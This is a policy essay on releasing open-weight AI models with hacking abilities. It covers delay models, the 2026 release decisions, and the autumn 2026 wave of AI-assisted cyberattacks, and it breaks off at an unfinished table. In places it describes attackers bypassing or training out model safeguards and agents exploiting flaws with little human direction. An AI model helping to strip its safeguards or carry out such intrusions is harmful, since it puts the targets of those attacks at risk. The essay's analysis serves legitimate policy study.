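In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the best models of the day from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. She argues that the best models will always need enormous amounts of computing, so governments can keep track of who is building them, but that a fixed ability takes less computing to reach every year. Trying to contain it permanently would be like controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to monitor ordinary people. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though inspectors had a scarce physical material, enriched uranium, to track.

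Toner thinks many advocates of openness stop after showing that permanent restriction would be oppressive and ineffective, which leaves the attacks unaddressed. She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparation might include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not a security specialist.

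Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying when an ability becomes widely available or by noticing the ability earlier. Toner supports limited efforts to delay availability, including keeping new frontier models private for a while. Testing models and forecasting future abilities can help people notice an ability earlier and start preparing sooner.

She doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short, the necessary changes may be too hard, or somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. When she wrote, open models took "months or years" to match the best private ones. For hacking, the lag is now only months, while many of the preparations she has in mind take years.

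One attempt to use the buffer is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. According to Commey, its job is to receive flaws found with AI, check and rank them, and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. In the announcement, the White House said that work had begun but gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were being fixed.

### A model of who gets delayed

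Commey's paper puts the argument about delay into mathematical form. It divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. If a developer withholds a model, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders look for a substitute. They might steal one, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. The main variables are:

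- λ (lambda), the rate at which a group obtains a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a group with a λ of 2 waits six months on average.
- q, how useful the model is to that group.
- μ (mu), the rate at which defenders with early access turn it into working protection.
- τ (tau), the length of their head start before the model becomes public.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so an immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to what that group can be expected to do by then. If q is 1 for every group, then after one year adversaries who would have found a substitute in six months on average gain 0.14 from the release, defenders who would have needed two years on average gain 0.61, and opportunistic attackers, who would hardly have looked for a substitute, gain almost the full 1.

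Withholding a model thus hinders amateurs most and the most capable adversaries least. Advocates of openness can argue from this that restriction mainly hurts defenders. Critics can argue that restriction keeps a powerful tool from a very large number of people who have nothing like it, which is the concern behind the fourth premise. Choosing between these arguments requires knowing how much harm the amateurs would do, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

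The model also gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that defenders finish putting protection in place before the adversaries get a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that the defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the head start ends.

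In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the head start lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989. Their product is 0.110, so the head start protects these defenders only 11% of the time. Making it longer would barely help, because they lose mostly by being much slower than the adversaries.

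Some of the patching figures allow a rough estimate for 2026. Under Commey's assumptions, Verizon's median of 43 days for fixing a listed flaw corresponds to an average of about two months, and its median of almost eight months for fixing weak passwords and excessive permissions corresponds to about a year. If adversaries wait an average of five months for an open-weight substitute, the chance that a head start works is as follows.

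| Length of head start | Defenders who need 2 months on average | Defenders who need 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 20% | 4% |
| Two months | 54% | 13% |
| Five months | 69% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% |

Quick defenders get almost all the benefit of withholding a model within five months. Slow defenders usually lose even if the developer never releases it. Helping them fix their passwords faster would do more for them than extending the delay by any amount.

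The figures are only indicative. Commey warns that the lag between closed and open releases differs from the time an adversary needs to obtain a substitute, which could be much shorter for a state that steals one. Defenders would also do more with a new model than fix known flaws.

The full version of Commey's model compares four policies: permanent control, a head start followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any safeguards. With the paper's main set of invented values, the head start narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. But when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, each policy was best in some of them. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases when the values varied over a narrow range and in 32% when they varied over a wide one. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to try and do not measure how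 likely each policy is to be right.

### Three release decisions

Developers used to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Commey notes that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 3.1 and R1 on the day they announced them. In 2026, developers of models with strong hacking abilities made three quite different choices about release.

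| Model | What the developer withheld | For how long | Who could use the model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The weights and general access | No release of the weights | About 50 organisations in April, and about 150 more from June |
| GLM-5.3 | The weights | About two weeks | Z.ai's customers, and selected security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Some of the training material on cyberattacks | Permanently, unless users train it back in | Anyone, once the weights came out in November |

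Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the closest example of a head start in Commey's sense. According to The Next Web, organisations in Project Glasswing can use the model without receiving its weights. Their advantage lasted less than five months, if Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3 at building exploits is a fair guide. Mozilla used the time to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but volunteer projects still hadn't patched most of the flaws reported to them when attackers became able to download a model of similar ability.

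Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but says the model's cyber abilities developed faster than expected. The biggest gains came in exploiting flaws, which Z.ai had not been aiming for, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards and let security partners test the model. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. During the delay, people could use the model only through a hosted version, which started at $18 a month and let Z.ai monitor their use.

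Two weeks is too short for most organisations to fix much. Strengthening safeguards is also a poor use of the time if users can remove them afterwards. A short delay is more useful for testing, because the developer can still cancel the release. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST records that the British and American institutes used that time to assess the model's hacking skills. They found it well behind the best closed models, which was somewhat reassuring. A worse result could have given Moonshot a reason to wait longer.

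The third approach limits what the model learns. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cybersecurity from the training text and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. This approach does not expire on a fixed date as a delay does, and it leaves the user with a model that lacks some of the knowledge instead of one that refuses to share it.

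The filtering had only a modest effect, though. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the predecessor scored 33%. The new model gained 48 points over that score and would have gained 57.5 without the filtering, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep and which is hard to separate from hacking. The filtered model still fails twice as often as it would have without filtering, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. That would hinder an attacker who has only one chance but matters less to one who can keep trying. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much extra training it would take to restore what the company left out.

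Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. This standard is more permissive than it sounds if the limit includes closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about level with Mythos 5, so its release didn't extend what the best models could do. But it did extend what people could use without an account, vetting or monitoring, and the marginal risk of the release depends on that increase.

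### The open letter and Amodei's answer

Kimi K3 also set off a public argument about whether governments should restrict open weights. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and several large security companies. Anthropic was the most prominent developer that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

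The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition mainly because it would concentrate advanced AI in a few companies. They argue that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". A customer who downloads a model can keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it.

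The temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable are an example of this worry. Whoever can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off a hospital or security team that relies on it, so no arrangement offers both reliable recall and complete independence from whoever can order it. That order may come from a foreign government. Fortune reports that the US government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

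Commercial interests can favour either restriction or open release. Commey observes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a company like Anthropic may restrict too much. Open release can win customers or undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse, so a company may also release too much. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that become more valuable when models are free. OpenAI signed in July, yet on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

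Amodei wrote in his answer, published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese models. Amodei thinks this would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He and the signatories agree on that proposal.

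The signatories and Amodei disagree about defence. The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. The refusals that Hugging Face met in July support the first point. Amodei rejects the assumption that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter is more cautious than his summary of it. It says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His main example of an advantage for attackers comes from biology, so it doesn't settle whether they have one in software.

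Commey suggests two ways to help defenders in Hugging Face's position without publishing a model. A developer could offer an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with a separate workspace and records that nobody can quietly alter. Or vetted operators of critical infrastructure could keep a copy of a strong model on their own machines. Both would leave out defenders whom nobody had thought to vet, and every extra copy could be stolen.

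The signatories also warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. The most capable open-weight models for hacking already come from China, so an American restriction would not remove them. This is the best argument against one country acting alone. In Commey's model, if an adversary has an adequate substitute, withholding another AI model only harms defenders, unless it still prevents some misuse by less capable attackers.

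It is weaker as an argument against any restraint, because Chinese developers and officials have also shown restraint. Moonshot filtered its training material, and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights. InternetUA, again citing Reuters, reports that in October China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting the export of automated tools for finding flaws.

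Amodei would rather slow the competitors than restrict the category. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips from China and stop industrial-scale *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. He says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so preventing it should lengthen the buffer. The signatories consider distillation generally legitimate and want targeted legal action against unlawful uses.

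An American official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at building exploits, since Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking. If so, the safeguards on a closed model also held back an open one, but only until Moonshot's next model, which was much better at hacking despite the filtering.

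Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and admits that they would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. If a closed model fails, its developer can add safeguards before selling it and strengthen them later if they prove inadequate. Users can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model, so the developer of one that fails would have to train the dangerous ability out, as Moonshot partly did, or keep the weights private until defenders had caught up.

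## Cyberattacks since strong open-weight models appeared

While Amodei and the signatories argued about who gains from open weights, attackers could already download very capable models. Lambert's timeline of major releases puts GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Both sides had predicted what would happen once such models were public, so the attacks of the following months are a partial test of their predictions.

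### Predictions from April to June

Lambert later collected three warnings from the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers zero-days for nearly all the software on Earth and that this "would be chaos". The next day Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

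In an earlier, less dramatic forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones. It also expected most groups, apart from the most capable states, to adapt commercial and open-source models.

In an April essay for Interconnects, Lambert predicted that a model like Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without arming everyone else. He was unsure how much specialist knowledge had gone into training it, and how much important software people could fix during months of private access. He accepted that hacking might be a red line beyond which open release became "morally grey", but was reassured that open models usually took 6 to 18 months to reproduce an ability of closed ones. The delay was shorter for building exploits, where GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison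 less than five months later.

Opinions differed again when GLM-5.2 came out. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) described open source as safe and secure. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards. But the article also quoted Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who said many of the AI-written exploits in real attacks weren't very good and few attackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

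These predictions are not equally easy to test.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: the abilities will spread soon and the fallout could be severe | Very little, because "could" allows for a mild outcome |
| Mowshowitz: attackers would have zero-days for nearly everything | Attackers with a comparable model still rely on old flaws |
| Wiblin: a disaster if criminals or hostile states get the model | They use a comparable model for a long time without causing one |
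| NCSC: more intrusions, by existing methods | No increase, or mostly new methods |
| Lambert in April: experts gain, most other people don't | Unskilled attackers succeed with open-weight models |

### Lambert's claim and his second thoughts

More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert concluded that the April warnings had been wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. In his view, his opponents were in effect predicting that current open-weight models would cripple the internet's infrastructure, and they seemed likely to be wrong.

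The weakest part of this argument is the inference from GLM-5.3 in September to Mythos in April, because Anthropic's partners spent the months in between fixing flaws. Someone with Mythos at the start of April, for example, could have searched a version of Firefox that still had the hundreds of bugs Mozilla fixed that month. A quiet September might therefore mean that withholding Mythos had worked. But the partners' head start can't fully explain a quiet September, because volunteer projects still had a large backlog of flaws to fix.

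A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported break-ins followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". By 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were asking whether they had been wrong about open-weight models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert, 2026). Five days later, Lambert published his answer, which largely stood by the claim but noted that he was not a security expert.

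He mainly conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and agreed that "fine" understated this to anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned of instability rather than catastrophe. He thought Mowshowitz's warning was more reasonable than the other two because there had been some chaos, though so far only for people who run large digital products. He took reports of overworked security staff as a sign that the system was working.

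With this clarification, Lambert's claim is compatible with almost any amount of extra work for technology companies. But he suggests a limit by contrasting that work with a situation in which "public infrastructure is actually going down". Widespread infrastructure failures caused by attackers using open-weight models would show that he was wrong.

### What officials and security companies reported

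In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a coming surge in incidents, but experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

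Three weeks later the NCSC said in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two statements may not conflict, because AI-assisted attacks could rise while exploitation as a whole grew more slowly than the number of known flaws. But the rise that the NCSC described in November had begun before or around the time when Lambert saw little sign of change, which suggests that evidence of attacks arrives late.

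None of the weaknesses involved was new, and Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that the attackers' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Companies that investigate computer break-ins had an exceptionally busy October. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms Reuters surveyed saw dramatic increases, though their figures measure different things.

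| Company | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled from October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Tripled |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% from October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% from October 2025 |
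| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% from October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | No change from October 2025 |

Calls and requests also rise when customers are worried, even if no one has attacked them. According to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), one company's analysts spent days that month sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Sabin also mentions that ransomware gangs had returned from their usual summer lull, which could inflate a comparison with the 2026 average but not one with the previous October. Still, Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first six months of the year. A company loses money when it refuses paying customers, so the staff shortage was probably real.

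Rapid7's figures are the most informative because they distinguish incidents by severity. Its vice president Christiaan Beek said minor intrusions were rising sharply but the number of severe incidents had stayed level. He said the volume had been climbing for a year, which would mean the rise began well before GLM-5.2 came out.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. The number of separate attacks may have risen less, because a break-in at one supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

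The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November had used AI, and the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026).

### Artex

Artex, a free agentic framework of the kind the NCSC described, comes up in these reports more often than any AI model. The Chinese security engineer Li Puhua published it in August, and it works with any large language model, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Attackers were using it that month, and it was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

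The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, and JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted much of it. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, they broke into a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI added that Artex let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

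On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of such tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses "Super Intelligence" here for what other agencies call AI. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the announcement gives no count of incidents and names no victims, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but require a person to approve payments. In September, Chismon considered defences like automatic containment immature.

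Artex is a problem for people who rely on the precedent, because it is an openly published security tool like Metasploit. Li removed it in October and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet up to 24 November, 90% of which first appeared after Li removed the tool. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers. Publishing Artex evidently helped attackers, so the autumn's attacks can't be blamed on the release of model weights alone. But Artex doesn't work without a model, and when someone runs it on a downloaded model, the model's developer has no account to close.

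### The PHP flaws

Defenders did better with PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could update. European governments took sites offline, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

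By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The episode fits Saxe's view that defenders can win by searching first, but five days is too short to be confident. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and 59 days after the PHP fixes is 19 December. The case also provides little evidence about open weights, since other companies' models found the flaws and the outcome depended largely on how quickly website owners updated. Even without mass exploitation, the response was disruptive, because websites closed and security staff spent days checking exploits that didn't work.

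### Which models the attackers used

Investigators can often recognise Artex from the traces it leaves, and the FBI has published a list of them. The model behind it is much harder to identify, because it runs on the attacker's computer or a hosting company's, and the victim sees only what it does. Uren explains that investigators know which models the man in Addis Ababa used because they obtained a copy of his working files.

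The developer of a closed model may find an attack in its logs, as Anthropic did with the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of 2025. Developers have no such logs for models that attackers download and run themselves. Attacks in which the model has been identified will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if attackers use open-weight models just as often. A count of confirmed cases would make open release look safer than it is.

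The best evidence that attackers use open-weight models comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said older open models such as DeepSeek had worked well enough for many of these groups (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder chose the target, asked an agent for a way in and gave hardly any other instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Uren had written in June that attackers could not simply ask open-weight models to carry out fully automated campaigns. The Argentine break-in is only one part of such a campaign, but tools like Artex have reduced how much the attacker has to do.

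Loui's evidence can support arguments for or against open release. If old open-weight models are good enough for attacks of this kind, then open release has already helped unskilled attackers, and nobody can withdraw those models. But withholding GLM-5.3 would then have prevented few of these attacks, because attackers would have used an older model.

A rough formula shows how much depends on what attackers would have done otherwise. Suppose the number of incidents rises by R. Let a be the share of the extra incidents that depended on AI, and o the share of those in which the attacker used an open-weight model. Let s be the share of these last incidents that would have happened anyway, for example with a resold account for a closed model. The number of extra incidents caused by open release is then

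M = R × a × o × (1 − s)

Suppose incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,700, similar to the increase at Kroll. If a is 0.8, o is 0.5 and s is 0.6, open release caused 112 of the 700 extra incidents. If a is 1, o is 0.8 and s is 0.2, it caused 448. Nobody knows any of the three shares, so the same rise is consistent with estimates that differ by a factor of four. The formula also leaves out attacks that defenders prevented with the same models.

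The timing of the rise does not show whether open-weight models caused it, either. Attacks increased soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but Artex came out in the same month, and closed models were improving too. The November outages show the risk of inferring a cause from timing. Microsoft 365 failed, American flights stopped for hours and several banks had problems within days of the FBI's first alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to Artex. Isolating the effect of the open-weight models would require a comparison with an autumn in which Artex existed and they did not, which nobody can observe.

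### How the predictions have fared

The NCSC's forecast has been the most accurate so far. Attacks have increased, and those the NCSC has seen exploit known weaknesses. Murphy and Stone also expected this, arguing that AI would make poorly defended organisations worth attacking. The flood of zero-days that Mowshowitz predicted has not appeared in the public reports, although defenders are most likely to miss attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

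Lambert's April prediction fits the evidence less well than his autumn one. In April he expected the best attackers to gain most, but the FBI describes a tool that helps people with little expertise, and Rapid7 saw more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones. The same figures fit his autumn claim of an acceleration without a step change. At Sygnia, where attacks tripled, "acceleration" seems too mild a word, but one month's figures can't show whether the increase will last.

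The disaster Wiblin described has not happened either, at least not on the scale the word suggests. The largest known loss of the autumn was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. Lambert cautions that such exchanges have a long history of thefts, so they are a poor guide to what AI has changed. Wiblin was also talking about Mythos in April, before defenders had used it to fix anything, so the events of the autumn don't directly test his claim.

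The autumn's attacks support the fourth premise of the difference argument more than the second. Attackers gained because a model did work that used to require skill and time, and they mostly used it on flaws that people had known about for years. Critics most emphasise the danger of a model that keeps finding new flaws after defenders fix the old ones, but so far this has happened mainly in laboratories and in defenders' own audits.

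It may be too early to see that danger in real attacks. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders. If an organization attacked with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November took as long, it would discover the attack in the second half of January. Attackers also need time to learn what a new model can do, as Baker's comments in June suggest.

Some people in the industry expect the surge to end. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the brush that feeds such fires. According to Sabin, some defenders expect the struggle to last 12 to 18 months. If they are right, attacks should ease between late 2027 and the spring of 2028, even though the models attackers have already downloaded will still work.

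## Harms that software patches cannot fix

The autumn's attackers broke into computers, mostly through weaknesses that a patch or a configuration change could have fixed. But unlike Metasploit and AFL, GLM-5.3 can also write convincing text and answer questions about biology, so anyone who downloads it for its hacking skills gets those abilities too. The precedent of published attack tools applies to these other abilities only if people can defend against their misuse in a similar way.

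### The GPT-2 debate

AI researchers first argued about this in 2019, over GPT-2, a language model that could not hack software. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and reported that it could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and released larger versions in stages over the next nine months.

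*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) compared publishing a model like GPT-2 without warning to a zero-day attack. Howard estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to build an equivalent, which gave everyone else some time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford the $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard did not reach a conclusion.

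Researchers who favoured openness borrowed from computer security too. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, which generated fake news articles, and Rowan Zellers defended its publication in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. He cited threat modelling, the practice of studying the attacks an adversary might use. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so withholding it would not stop a serious adversary. Grover could also detect fake articles, telling its own from human ones with at least 92% accuracy. Even so, the team gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it.

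Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show how easy it was. One, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The other, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was too long, because security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

Gokaslan's comparison shows where the language borrowed from security no longer fits. Security researchers delay disclosure so that the software's maker can write a patch. OpenAI could share GPT-2 with partners who studied misuse, but none of them could patch readers' habit of trusting fluent text. Delaying release still gave people time to look for misuse and discuss what to do, but the time it takes to write a patch was no guide to how long the delay should last.

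### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper in response to this debate. Their framework for deciding whether a publication reduces misuse comes down to five questions:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another?
2. Can they use it, or do they also need money, equipment and further expertise?
3. How many more people will work on a defence once they know about the threat?
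4. Does an effective defence exist?
5. What does it cost to spread that defence to everyone who needs it?

The first two questions also apply to defenders. For example, a warning is of little use to a company that already knows about the threat. The table applies the questions to a software flaw and to two of the paper's other examples, research on dangerous pathogens and the 2003 discovery about master keys.

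| | Software flaw | Pathogen research | Master-key weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Rarely, because discoveries take scarce expertise | Often, because burglars and students kept rediscovering it |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if somebody publishes an exploit | Only with laboratory skills, equipment and materials | Easily |
| Who works on a defence? | The maker's programmers and outside researchers | Medical and public-health researchers | Lock designers and locksmiths |
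| Does a defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | For some diseases; HIV still has no vaccine | Only a different lock system |
| What does it cost to spread? | Little, where updates are automatic | A lot, because people need the vaccine or treatment itself | A lot, because each building needs new locks |

Knowledge of an attack also has to be useful for defence. A programmer who understands a software flaw knows what to change. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a design for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would mostly have helped countries threaten one another.

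The cost of new locks is only one side of the master-key example. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, privately showed the weakness to the lock industry and the police for some months before publishing it. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) explains that he published it after seeing signs that criminals were already sharing the details. Most of the angry locksmiths who wrote to him complained both that everyone knew about the weakness and that it was too dangerous to publish.

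In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze replied that locksmiths had reportedly kept the weakness secret for more than half a century, while customers kept buying vulnerable locks and resistant designs failed in the market because nobody knew they were needed. He wrote in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that computer security had originally taken the idea of publishing weaknesses from locksmiths, who had since returned to secrecy.

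Publication can therefore improve a physical system by changing what people buy, but only slowly. Suppose owners replace their locks every 25 years and choose only resistant designs once they know about the weakness. Each year 4% of buildings become safe, so 60% are still vulnerable after ten years. In Qualys's data on software, only 9% of cases were still open after one year.

### When the weakness is a human habit

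Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice. Even warning the public can do harm, since people who become suspicious of fake news may also stop believing true news.

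The best reply in 2019 was automatic detection of fakes, as Grover did, but a propagandist with the same detector can discard every article it catches. When Grover's developers tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector had many of them to train on. Detectors also flag genuine articles. If a detector is right 95% of the time and one article in 100 is fake, then among 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be genuine. A detector for cloned voices would also have to monitor people's telephone calls.

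This objection to openness concerns what an attacker exploits, whereas the difference argument concerns what the tool can do without an expert. Either can be right even if the other is wrong. A person had to direct everything GPT-2 wrote, and someone using a voice cloner still has to make the call and ask for money, but both tools can be used to exploit human habits that nobody can patch. GLM-5.3 can build an attack on Firefox with little help, but Mozilla can patch the flaws that attack uses. A good record of patching software therefore doesn't mean that publishing a voice cloner is safe.

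### Marginal risk, one misuse at a time

Most discussions of open models in the following years did not compare them with what attackers already had. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for doing so. An analyst should take one kind of misuse and work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
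2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six were insufficient to show that open models added risk, but not necessarily wrong. They then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse themselves.

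| | Automated flaw-finding | Fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
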